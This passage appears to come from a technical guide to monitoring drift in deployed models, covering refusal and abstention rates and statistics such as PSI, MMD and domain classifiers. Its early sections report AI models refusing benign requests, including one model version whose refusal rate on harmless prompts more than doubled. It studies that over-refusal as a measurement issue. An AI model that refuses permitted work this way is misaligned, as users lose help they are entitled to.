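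Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, refused 33% of benign requests, 92% of borderline ones and all of the highest-risk ones. Grok 4.20, from xAI, refused 3%, 54% and 82%. Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for these increases, because tuberculosis is one of the most studied diseases in the world and the prompts ask for the same steps at each risk level. Refusal rates also depend on the provider. Nine of the 19 models refused fewer than 10% of even the highest-risk requests.

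Refusal rates also depend on the type of task. When the target was a harmless human protein, Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. A laboratory that moved from routine structure prediction to routine enzyme design could therefore see its refusal rate rise eightfold.

Refusal rates on older public benchmarks also vary with what the prompts ask for. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public collections. The models refused 60% to 98% of the harmful requests in HarmBench (2024), but fewer than 3% of the prompts in XSTest (2023), which are safe but superficially resemble dangerous ones. Neither collection is new, and they differ mainly in what the prompts ask for.

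A rise in policy refusals can be good evidence that the subjects of requests have changed, which is a distribution shift, but it is weak evidence that the model's answers have become less accurate. An unfamiliar but harmless subject, such as a new type of pet insurance, may not change the refusal rate.

### How the count is made

The simplest way to count refusals is string matching, which searches the start of each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". Jordan compared this with labels from two language models from other providers, which read each request and reply. A reply counted as a refusal only when both models labelled it as one. A third count adds the prompts that the provider's filter blocked.

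| Method of counting | GPT-5 mini | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | 32.8% | 7.0% |
| Two judges, prompts that reached the model | 20.9% | 11.5% |
| Two judges plus filter blocks, all prompts | 20.9% | 20.7% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 mini refused almost five times as often as Anthropic's Opus 5 when refusals were identified by string matching. The two rates were nearly equal when filter blocks were also counted. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered, whereas Opus 5 tended to refuse in conversational language without stock phrases. A new model version that only changed how it opens its responses could therefore set off an alarm based on string matching.

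The filter stopped 794 prompts sent to Opus 5 and the model itself refused 790, so the filter accounted for slightly more than half of the refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look risky, the filter stopped 17.4% of prompts and the model refused another 6.2%, so nearly three-quarters of the apparent over-refusals came from the filter. Other models had few blocks or none. Jordan identified the blocks from the stop reasons and error codes that providers return with each response. Operators can log the same codes to avoid mistaking a change in the filter for a change in the model.

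Judges also make errors. Jordan's judges could label a reply as complying, partly complying, refusing or asking for clarification, and many replies fall near a boundary between labels. If a user asks what dose of lemon juice cures cancer and the model replies that none does, the reply counts as complying under the rubric, because the user got correct information. If the user asks for an article promoting the cure and the model only corrects the premise, the reply counts as refusing. Jordan checked 100 replies, weighted towards difficult cases, and agreed with the judges on 81 of the 89 where the judges agreed with each other. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges had counted the reply as declined and Jordan had read it as an answer.

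A model's refusal rate depends on which replies count as refusals, and especially on whether partial compliance does. RefusalBench sorts replies into full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-response. It counts direct refusals and non-responses as refusals in its methods section, but direct and indirect refusals in its results. The two definitions give similar rates for many models, but on the highest-risk prompts, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a refusal rate of 9% under the first and 17% under the second. If partial compliance counts as well, the rate is 81%. An operator can use any of these definitions for monitoring, as long as the baseline and later counts use the same one.

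### Changes in the rate with the same inputs

RefusalBench tested three successive versions of Claude Opus on identical prompts. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 refused 32.9% and 33.3% of the benign requests, and version 4.7 refused 76.6%. Across all three risk levels, the versions refused 75.0%, 75.0% and 90.9% of requests, respectively.

Random variation can't explain the jump in refusals between versions 4.6 and 4.7. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 gave different outcomes in only 6 of 703 matched trials, three in each direction. Between 4.6 and 4.7, 112 trials changed from an answer to a refusal and one changed the other way. On a service that received only such benign requests, the refusal rate would have risen from about 33% to 77% on the day of the upgrade, with no shift in the requests. Weidener and colleagues measured the whole service, including any filters, so their figures don't show whether the model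 or a filter changed. Replaying fixed prompts still distinguishes a change in the service from a change in its users.

Operators can themselves cause jumps in the refusal rate by editing the system prompt, a standing instruction that most services send the model before each conversation. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative wordings of the system prompt on 36 of their test prompts. The refusal rates of two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points across the wordings, while those of models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon varied by 27 to 87 points. Operators therefore need a new baseline after editing the system prompt, even if the edit does not mention refusals.

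An operator may not know that the model has changed. Of the nine models in Jordan's main experiment, only GPT-5 mini had an identifier tied to a fixed snapshot. The provider can replace the model behind any of the other eight identifiers without the operator changing anything.

Frequent model updates make a baseline refusal rate go out of date quickly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a language model that Meta built for the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta deployed eight of them between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one every five weeks. The team tracked false refusals, meaning replies that wrongly decline a normal request, and aimed to reduce them through training. When developers want the refusal rate to change between versions like this, the old version's baseline stops being valid as soon as the new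 version launches.

Some of the prompts behind Meta's false-refusal figures came from live traffic. If a team draws a new sample for each model version, the difference between versions reflects both the change in the model and any change in what users ask. Nie and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning users to the old or new model over the same week, although they mainly measured how much people used the service.

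### The effect of an extra option

Changing the form of a question can be enough to raise a model's abstention rate. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 1,000 logic problems, each a list of facts and a conclusion to mark true or false. Every problem had a definite answer, but when the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average.

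The wording of the option hardly mattered. When "Triangular" or "Cerulean" replaced "Unknown", the models chose the meaningless word almost as often. In one reply, the model explained that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Replacing true and false with lettered options also made little difference. But when "Unknown" was added to questions that already had four options, the models chose it only about 2% of the time.

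The models did not consistently abstain more on harder types of question. On the true-or-false problems from FOLIO, one of the two logic collections, they were 84% to 88% accurate without the "Unknown" option and chose it 15% to 22% of the time when they had it. On LogiQA, a four-option logic exam, they were 51% to 73% accurate without the option and chose it 4% to 7% of the time when they had it. If a service's traffic moved from LogiQA to FOLIO, its abstention rate would rise even though the questions had become easier.

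An operator can avoid part of this problem by keeping the answer options constant and counting abstentions separately for each type of question. That doesn't help with free-form chat, where users word their own questions and there are no fixed types.

### Unanswerable and unfamiliar questions

Within one question type, the models that Ling and colleagues tested chose "Unknown" more often on problems that needed more steps of deduction. They chose it far more often on a separate set of problems where it was the correct answer because the facts did not settle the conclusion.

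The headline result, a 19.8-percentage-point fall in accuracy on the true-or-false problems, makes the abstentions look worse than they were because it counts every "Unknown" as an error. Without the "Unknown" option, the models got 79% of the problems right. With it, they were right on about 91% of the problems they answered. When the researchers removed the option and reran the declined problems, the models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The declined problems were therefore harder than average, but the models could solve many of them.

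A new model version can weaken this link between abstaining and difficulty. *AbstentionBench: Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tests whether models decline questions for several reasons, including missing context. Ling and colleagues cite it for a 24% drop in abstention performance after fine-tuning. An operator who switches to a model trained this way might see fewer "I don't know" answers and mistake the decline for better knowledge or easier questions.

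Success on benchmarks of unanswerable questions would not show that a model abstains when its inputs are unfamiliar, which is what a shift monitor needs. An insurance customer who asks about next year's premium is asking a familiar question that nobody can answer yet. A question in Zulu about flood cover may be unlike anything in the insurer's calibration data, even though the answer is in the policy. In systems that abstain by threshold, abstentions can also fail to track whether a question is answerable. In SHIFT-JEV, deleting the correct option caused about as many abstentions as harmless edits to the options did.

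### A change in the mix of languages

Translation is a fairly direct test because it changes a question's form but keeps its content. *HealMed* (2026) is a set of medical questions in nine languages, with translations that medical experts checked and revised. For each language, *HealMed* collected 400 free-form answers from each of four models and counted explicit refusals that gave no useful information.

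OpenAI's GPT-4o never refused a question in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese or Japanese. It refused 0.25% of questions in Chinese, 0.25% in Thai, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. Of its 16 refusals, 14 were in Swahili or Zulu, so the rate was higher in languages that are scarcer in training data. *HealMed* cautions that provider policies may contribute to such differences, so a refusal did not necessarily mean that the model didn't know the answer.

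The other three models, GPT-5.4, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, refused nothing in Swahili or Zulu. But on the benchmark's multiple-choice and inference questions, all three were less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages. The gap was 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points across the five proprietary models that took those questions. For these three models, a refusal monitor would have missed both the change of language and the modest loss of accuracy that came with it.

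Even GPT-4o's response would take a lot of traffic to detect. Its average refusal rate over the nine languages was 0.44%. Suppose a service's traffic is spread evenly over these languages, and then a tenth of it moves from that mix to Zulu. The overall refusal rate becomes

0.9 × 0.44% + 0.1 × 2.0% ≈ 0.6%.

By the formula above, an operator needs about 12,400 requests to detect this rise with 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, and would expect 74 refusals among them instead of 55. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the operator needs nearly 20,000 requests. These figures are rough because the Zulu rate is estimated from only eight refusals. Its 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 0.9% to 3.9%, and the number of requests needed is about 150,000 at the lower rate and under 3,000 at the higher one.

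A small change in the subjects people ask about can move the refusal rate much more than a large change in the language they use, which makes it much easier to detect. If 1% of traffic moved to borderline biology, and the model refused those requests as often as Opus 4.6 did, a refusal rate of 0.44% would rise to about 1.35%. Detecting that rise would take about 500 requests.

Counting the languages of requests detects a change in the mix of languages far more efficiently than counting refusals. In the example, the share of requests in Zulu rises from 11% to 20%. A test on that share needs about a hundred requests, less than a hundredth of the number that a test on refusals needs for the same power and false-alarm rate.

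## Statistics that compare live inputs with calibration data

Counting the languages in a window is a simple way to measure how far live inputs differ from the calibration data. Most monitors compute an input drift statistic for one feature at a time, such as page count, brightness or language. Images and free text have no ready-made list of features, so monitors compare embeddings or the model's outputs instead.

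### Four measures for a single feature

The population stability index, or PSI, comes from credit scoring. The operator divides a feature's range into bins and compares qⱼ, the share of calibration inputs in bin j, with pⱼ, the share of live inputs in the same bin:

PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ / qⱼ).

Suppose the insurer sets four brightness bins that each hold a quarter of the calibration documents, and one day's live shares are 0.20, 0.22, 0.26 and 0.32. The four terms are 0.0112, 0.0038, 0.0004 and 0.0173, so the PSI is 0.033. By the customary rule, a PSI below 0.1 means the population is stable, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value indicates a material change, so this day counts as stable.

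Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, mⱼ = (pⱼ + qⱼ)/2:

JSD = ½ Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / mⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ qⱼ ln(qⱼ / mⱼ).

In the example it is 0.0041. For small shifts it is about an eighth of the PSI, so the two rank small shifts almost identically.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic needs no bins. If F(x) is the share of calibration inputs with a value of at most x, and G(x) is the same share for live inputs, the statistic is the largest gap between them:

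D = maxₓ |F(x) − G(x)|.

At the three inner bin edges, F is 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and G is 0.20, 0.42 and 0.68, so D is at least 0.08.

The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two curves, W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx. It equals the average distance values must move to turn one distribution into the other. If every page becomes 5 units darker, W is 5. In the example, W is 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.07 = 0.20 bins.

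Rearranging the same four live shares shows how the measures differ.

| Live shares, darkest to brightest | PSI | Jensen–Shannon | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Wasserstein, in bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.22, 0.26, 0.32 | 0.033 | 0.0041 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 0.20, 0.32, 0.22, 0.26 | 0.033 | 0.0041 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

In the first row, pages have become brighter across the whole range. In the second, a few documents have moved to a neighbouring bin. Tom (2022) points out in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability* that PSI treats every variable as a set of unordered categories, so it can't distinguish these two changes. This is an advantage for features with no natural order, such as language. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) notes that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is hard to use on such features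 because it depends on the order of the categories.

The Wasserstein distance is the only one of the four that reflects how far values move. If 2% of the insurer's documents grow from 12 pages to 62, W is one page. D can't exceed 0.02, because only 2% of documents changed, and the PSI stays at zero if the top bin is "ten pages or more". But a single corrupted file recorded as a million pages long would add 500 pages to W in a window of 2,000 documents.

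PSI is better at detecting growth in a rare group, provided that the group has its own bin. Suppose square images rise from 0.1% of documents to 2%. A window of 2,000 would then contain about 40 of them instead of 2, far too many to attribute to chance, although D would change by less than 0.02. But software often chooses bins so that each holds a similar share of the baseline data. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* describes a procedure that usually makes ten bins, each with about 10% of that data. The square images would then share a bin with many ordinary ones and raise that bin's share from 10% to 11.7%, and a chi-square test on the ten bins would not be significant.

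PSI becomes infinite when a bin that contains calibration data has no live inputs. Replacing the zero with a small share avoids this, but the result depends on the share chosen. If the bin holds 5% of the calibration data, a replacement of 0.001 makes it contribute 0.19 to PSI. A replacement of 0.0001 raises that to 0.31, which is enough by itself to indicate a material change. Jensen–Shannon divergence needs no replacement because it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) notes. The same empty bin contributes 0.017 to it.

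### Size and significance

The PSI of 0.033 counts as stable, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Out of 2,000 documents, the insurer expected 500 in each bin and got 400, 440, 520 and 640. Pearson's chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

(100² + 60² + 20² + 140²) / 500 = 67.2.

With four bins, the statistic has three degrees of freedom, and without a shift it would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time. The chance of a value as high as 67 would be less than one in a trillion. If the insurer had seen the same shares in only 200 documents, the statistic would be 6.7, and values above that occur about 8% of the time without a shift.

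PSI estimates the size of a shift, while the chi-square test measures the evidence that a shift occurred. With enough data, a test detects changes too small to matter. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues, men make up 50% of a bank's 100,000 customers at first and 50.5% later. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, but the PSI is only 0.0001. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest reporting the overlap, Σⱼ min(pⱼ, qⱼ), which is easier to explain to people without statistical training. The overlap is 99.5% for the bank and 92% for the insurer's brightness bins.

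A fixed PSI limit can cause false alarms when samples are small, because random variation alone makes the PSI positive. For two samples of n and m inputs in B bins, with no shift, PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. The average PSI is therefore about (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m). With ten bins and 100 inputs in each sample, this is 9 × 0.02 = 0.18. Even without any shift, the PSI would exceed 0.1 about 83% of the time and 0.25 almost 19% of the time.

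| Live inputs | Calibration inputs | Average PSI with no shift, ten bins | PSI exceeded 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 0.020 | 0.048 |
| 2,000 | 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |

The figures in the top row are slightly too low because the chi-square approximation is less accurate in small samples. For the insurer's daily window, a limit of 0.015 would give a 1% false-alarm rate. The usual limit of 0.1 is more than six times as high.

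The customary limits do not come from any such calculation. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces both the limits and the name "population stability index" to Lewis's 1994 work on credit scoring, which gave the limits in an example without formulating a statistical hypothesis. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) says that practitioners use the limits without reference to false-alarm or miss rates.

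Potgieter and colleagues simulated how often a bank would rebuild its model under the 0.25 limit. With 50 borrowers in ten risk categories and no shift, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples. With a true divergence of 0.1, it reached the limit in 55% of samples of 50 borrowers but only 0.03% of samples of 500. The same shift would therefore usually lead to a rebuild in a small portfolio and almost never in a large one, even though a divergence of 0.1 is well below the limit.

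They propose testing whether any category's share has moved by more than a tolerance δ, instead of whether the shares have moved at all. However, their recommended δ is a multiple of the standard error, so it shrinks as the sample grows. With their settings, δ is 4 percentage points for 50 borrowers in five categories and 0.15 points for 10,000 borrowers in twenty categories. A large bank would still get alarms about trivial changes unless it based δ on the size of shift it can safely ignore.

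An operator could also report a confidence interval. Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, derive a standard error for PSI,

SE = √(Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)² (1/nⱼ + 1/mⱼ)),

where nⱼ and mⱼ are the numbers of live and calibration inputs in bin j. With 5,000 calibration documents, the insurer's PSI is 0.033 ± 0.009, which is well below 0.1. They computed weekly intervals for the number of credit inquiries about loan applicants. The PSI jumped in April 2020, when lockdowns cut the sample to as few as 82 applications in a week, and the interval was very wide. From May it was lower but stayed elevated, with intervals clear of zero, and they count only this second movement as real drift.

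A PSI interval that excludes zero is weak evidence of drift, because PSI is never negative and sampling noise raises it. With ten equal bins, the interval excludes zero whenever the corresponding chi-square statistic is above about 3.84, which happens 92% of the time when there is no shift. A chi-square test is better for establishing that a shift has occurred, and the interval is then useful for describing its size.

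The choice of limit matters more than the choice of divergence. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) derives chi-square limits for Jensen–Shannon divergence and tests them on simulated default probabilities. Jensen–Shannon divergence had the false-alarm rate closest to the 5% target. With 200 inputs in each sample, its detection power was 27%, against 32% for PSI. PSI's higher false-alarm rate probably explains at least part of its extra power.

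### Many features at once

If the insurer tests 50 independent features at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. On average, 2.5 features raise a false alarm in each window.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For a permitted rate of 5%, each of the 50 features is tested at 0.1%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5% even if the features are dependent. The Šidák correction tests each feature at 1 − (1 − α)^(1/K) for K tests, which gives 0.1025% here. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that the Šidák correction relies on independence, so it requires a stronger assumption for only a slightly higher threshold. Repeating the tests every day multiplies false alarms in the same way and requires a separate correction.

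The Bonferroni correction lowers detection power. A window just large enough to detect a change in one feature's average 80% of the time at the 5% level detects it only 31% of the time at the 0.1% level. Getting back to 80% takes 2.2 times as many inputs. The required window grows slowly as more features are added. With 768 features, a common length for an embedding, it is three times as large as for one feature. If many features measure nearly the same thing, Bonferroni is stricter than necessary, and dropping the duplicates restores some power.

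Testing each feature separately also misses changes in how features combine. Suppose half of the insurer's calibration documents are handwritten and half are in colour, and 90% of the handwritten ones are in colour. Later, half are still handwritten and half in colour, but only 10% of the handwritten ones are in colour. Single-feature tests would find no change, although the most common kinds of document have become the rarest. A chi-square test on the four combinations would detect this. But 50 yes-or-no features have more than 10¹⁵ combinations, and nearly all of them would contain no documents.

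### Comparing embeddings

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole vectors without bins. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines it as the largest difference in averages that any function in a certain class can produce between two distributions P and Q:

MMD(P, Q) = sup over ‖f‖ ≤ 1 of (E_P[f(X)] − E_Q[f(Y)]).

A kernel k(u, v), which measures the similarity of two vectors, determines the class of functions. The usual choice is k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²), which equals 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Comparing only average embeddings would miss some changes, such as typical documents being replaced by equal numbers of documents at opposite extremes.

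For calibration embeddings x₁, …, xₙ and live embeddings y₁, …, yₘ, the usual estimate is

MMD² = [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(nm)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The estimate is the average similarity among calibration documents plus the average similarity among live documents, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. If these averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the estimate is 0.60 + 0.62 − 1.10 = 0.12. When there is no shift, the estimate varies around zero and can be negative.

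A common rule sets σ from the median distance between embeddings. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) takes the median over calibration and recent inputs together, while Leong fixes σ at calibration. Fixing σ makes the results easier to follow over time, because MMD² values from different kernels are not comparable, as *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes. If σ changes with every window, MMD² can change even when the difference between the distributions does not.

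MMD² has no universal limit like PSI's 0.1, so monitors usually judge it with a permutation test. If there is no shift, it makes no difference which documents have the label "calibration" and which have the label "live". The monitor pools the documents, shuffles the labels, recomputes MMD² and repeats this N times. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022), a work on bacterial genetics, gives the standard p-value:

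p = (number of shuffles with MMD² at least as large as the observed value + 1) / (N + 1).

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The monitor needs to compute the similarities only once, because shuffling changes only which of the three averages each similarity belongs to. Even so, 5,000 calibration documents and 2,000 live ones require about 24.5 million similarities, one for each pair. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) presents a version that runs hundreds of times faster but loses a factor of about √2 in power. Leong avoids shuffling for each window by setting the alarm limit in advance from 1,000 shuffles of the reference embeddings.

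Shuffling gives the right false-alarm rate only if the documents are interchangeable. Documents that arrive in bundles cause extra false alarms, as they do in counts of abstentions, because shuffling splits the bundles and makes the shuffled values vary less than values from real windows. Shuffling whole bundles fixes this. Routine variation in traffic causes a similar problem. For example, an insurer whose calibration sample came only from weekdays should expect alarms on Saturdays. In Leong's experiments with classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor's false-alarm rate rose 5.4-fold on mixed production traffic unless its limit came from representative traffic.

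MMD is also weak at detecting changes that affect only part of the traffic. If a fraction δ of live inputs comes from a new source and the rest are unchanged, the mean embedding moves δ times as far as it would if all inputs came from the new source, so MMD² is δ² times as large. When a tenth of the inputs are new, MMD² is a hundredth as large.

### Training a classifier to tell old from new

A domain classifier predicts whether an input comes from the calibration data or the live data. The monitor labels calibration inputs 0 and live inputs 1, trains the classifier on half of them, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the inputs have not shifted, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy is about 50% when there are equal numbers of calibration and live inputs. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) credits this approach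 to Lopez-Paz and Oquab in 2017.

A binomial test checks whether a classifier trained to tell live inputs from calibration data is more accurate than guessing. At the 5% level, the classifier has to get at least 59 of 100 held-out inputs right, or 527 of 1,000. The groups should be of equal size, or the test should allow for the imbalance, because with 5,000 calibration documents and 500 live ones, a classifier that always answers "calibration" is 91% accurate.

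Unlike MMD, a domain classifier learns which differences separate the samples, and it can rank documents by how typical of the new data they look. But it needs enough inputs to learn from, and it uses any difference it finds. If the insurer's documents carry printed dates, a classifier that reads the year can separate last year's calibration data from this year's documents almost perfectly, even though nothing relevant to the categories has changed.

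### Using the model's own outputs

Black-box shift detection compares the deployed model's answers on calibration and live inputs. Rabanser and colleagues credit it to earlier work by Lipton and others on label shift. If ŷ is the model's answer, label shift leaves p(ŷ | y) unchanged, so the live distribution of answers is

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ | y) q(y).

The confusion matrix gives p(ŷ | y), the probability of each answer for each true category. If this matrix is invertible, any change in the shares of the true categories also changes the distribution of answers. Suppose the insurer's classifier recognises 80% of repair estimates and mistakes 2% of other documents for estimates. When the hailstorm raises the true share of estimates from 10% to 40%, the predicted share rises from 9.8% to 33.2%. If two categories produce the same pattern of answers, the matrix is not invertible, and one category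 could replace the other without changing the distribution of answers.

A monitor can apply a chi-square test to the predicted categories, or a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the probabilities for each category, with a Bonferroni correction. The second method was the strongest competitor to coverage-based detection in Bar-Shalom and colleagues' experiments. Because it uses the model's confidence, it can detect a shift that changes none of the predicted categories.

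Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They tested raw pixels, several compressed versions with 32 numbers per image, the outputs of an image classifier, and a domain classifier. One of the compressed versions came from an autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to a short vector, whose weights were random and untrained. The simulated shifts included noise, rotations, missing digits and adversarial changes, and affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. They averaged each result over five random splits and tested at the 5% significance level. The table shows how often selected methods detected a shift, by the number of live images.

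| Representation and test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Predicted category, chi-square | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier, binomial | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

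Running a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each output probability worked best overall, even when the shift was not a label shift. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the Bonferroni correction to make the separate tests much less sensitive. The correction is mild for ten output probabilities, each tested at 0.5%, but severe for MNIST's 784 pixels, each tested at about 0.006%. The domain classifier was almost useless with ten images but caught up as the sample size grew.

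The averages depend heavily on the mix of shifts. With 10,000 images, the best method detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time. With 20 images, it detected every case in which all the digits were zeros and some were also distorted. When some of the zeros were removed, the detection rate was 7% with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. Shifts that affected fewer of the images also needed far larger samples. MMD needed 1,000 images to detect 44% of the shifts that affected a tenth of the data, but 50 images to detect 41% of those that affected half of it. This 20-fold difference in sample size is close to the 25-fold difference that the δ² rule suggests.

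Two of the detected shifts were harmless. In the first, the classifier was trained on photographs of objects taken from one side and then given photographs taken from the other. The tests detected the change clearly, but accuracy did not fall. In the second, the tests found a difference between MNIST's training and test sets, which researchers usually treat as samples from one distribution. The sixes were drawn slightly differently, and a test on them gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

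These experiments used small images and mostly artificial shifts, so the ranking of methods may not hold for documents or prompts. The researchers left language as an open question.

### Tests on text and prompts

Some unwanted changes in text can be detected only by examining many inputs together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) addresses attempts to copy a language model by sending it many queries. Each query can look ordinary, so the method tests whether the embeddings of a window of queries differ from those of normal traffic.

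*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) presents a simpler test for text embeddings. The test pools the two samples and counts how many reference items have another reference item as their nearest neighbour. With 500 items in each sample and no shift, the expected count is 500 × 499/999, or about 250, and a higher count suggests that the samples occupy different regions. An exact formula gives the count's variance under shuffling, so the test doesn't need to shuffle the data. It was competitive with kernel methods on synthetic data and at detecting machine-written text and false statements by language models, but none of these tasks involves monitoring a stream of live prompts.

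Leong tested shift detection on streams of prompts, using four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared each classifier's latest scores with a fixed reference sample. It detected the shift in 86.8% of runs, where a detection counted only if the alarm came after the shift began and the test raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. The task was fairly easy because the reference prompts were harmless and most of the shifted ones were harmful. Leong says the result measures how well the test detects a constructed change in scores, not how well it detects a loss of accuracy.

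*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies naturally occurring shifts in WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. It compares samples of 1,000 prompts from different periods, user groups and locations. One of its measures, MAUVE, divides the embedding space into regions and compares how the prompts are distributed over them, much as PSI does with bins. The MAUVE score is close to 1 for similar samples and close to 0 for very different ones.

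Random samples from the whole collection had an average MAUVE score of 0.96. Like a permutation test, they provide a baseline for the score without a shift. The average was 0.61 between groups of users, 0.54 between periods and 0.05 between locations. The score for locations may partly reflect language, because one of the examples from Paris is in French even though the researchers kept only English prompts.

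Perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability, stayed much closer to its value for random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that the models were pretrained on so much text that they assigned low probability to few prompts. An operator who monitored only perplexity could therefore have missed most of the change.

They also fine-tuned models on one set of prompts and used a language model to judge their answers against those of models fine-tuned on data like the new prompts. The models without such data lost 44% of comparisons across periods, 87% across user groups and 88% across locations. User groups had the smallest measured shift but almost the largest loss. Unlike the others, the comparison across periods used models fine-tuned on prompts from overlapping periods, which would have made their answers more alike.

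### What an embedding leaves out

A monitor that uses embeddings can detect a shift only if the shift changes the distribution of the embeddings. Rabanser and colleagues note that it is easy to construct cases where the distribution of inputs shifts but the distribution of their compressed versions does not, because many inputs share the same compressed version. They expected such cases to be rare unless someone created them on purpose. But an embedding can also weaken a shift without hiding it completely, and the monitor then needs a much larger window to detect it.

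If the sums in the insurer's repair estimates doubled, an embedding trained to capture the topic of a text might barely change, but a simple test on the sums would detect the difference immediately. A new letterhead could greatly change an image embedding while leaving the extracted text the same. In either case, the classifier's output probabilities would change only if its answers or confidence were affected.

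Two representations can give opposite results for the same texts. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared how much human writing and language models' writing change over time. The human texts changed more in most matched pairs when measured with sentence embeddings, which represent meaning, but in only 22% to 26% of pairs when measured with TF–IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. A different sentence embedding also showed the human texts changing more, in about 68% of pairs, so the choice between meaning and word counts mattered more here than the choice of embedding model. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) also warns that tests can give different results in different representations.

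An operator can cover more kinds of shift by combining a few representations, such as the classifier's output probabilities, a text embedding, and simple features like language and page count. Each extra test requires a stricter limit for the others, but with three tests the Bonferroni limit is still 1.7%. The embedding model also has to stay the same. If its provider updates it, every vector can change, and the monitor will report a large shift even though customers are sending the same documents. An operator who stores the calibration documents as well as their embeddings can recompute the baseline with the new model.

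## Latency, output length and computation per request

Most servers already log how long each request takes, so response time is the easiest of these signals to collect. It can help detect unfamiliar inputs only if the system does more computation on some inputs than on others.

Many classifiers use the same amount of computation for every input of a given size. In a fixed-depth network, for example, each input passes through every layer, so an ordinary invoice and a restaurant menu need the same number of operations if their images are the same size. Response time then depends on input size and server load, not on how closely the input resembles the training data. If the insurer's classifier slows down because documents have become longer, page count shows the change more directly than latency does.

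Computation per request varies more in networks that can stop early, in cascades that pass some inputs to a second model, and in language models that write out their reasoning.

### Exit depth as a form of coverage

An early-exit network has a small classifier attached to several of its layers. It stops at the first one whose confidence reaches a threshold, and only inputs that never reach it go through the whole network. In *CEEBERT*, Bajpai and Hanawal (2024) take the cost of an input to be proportional to the number of layers it passes through, because every layer of the language models they study needs the same amount of computation. If nᵢ inputs exit at layer i, then

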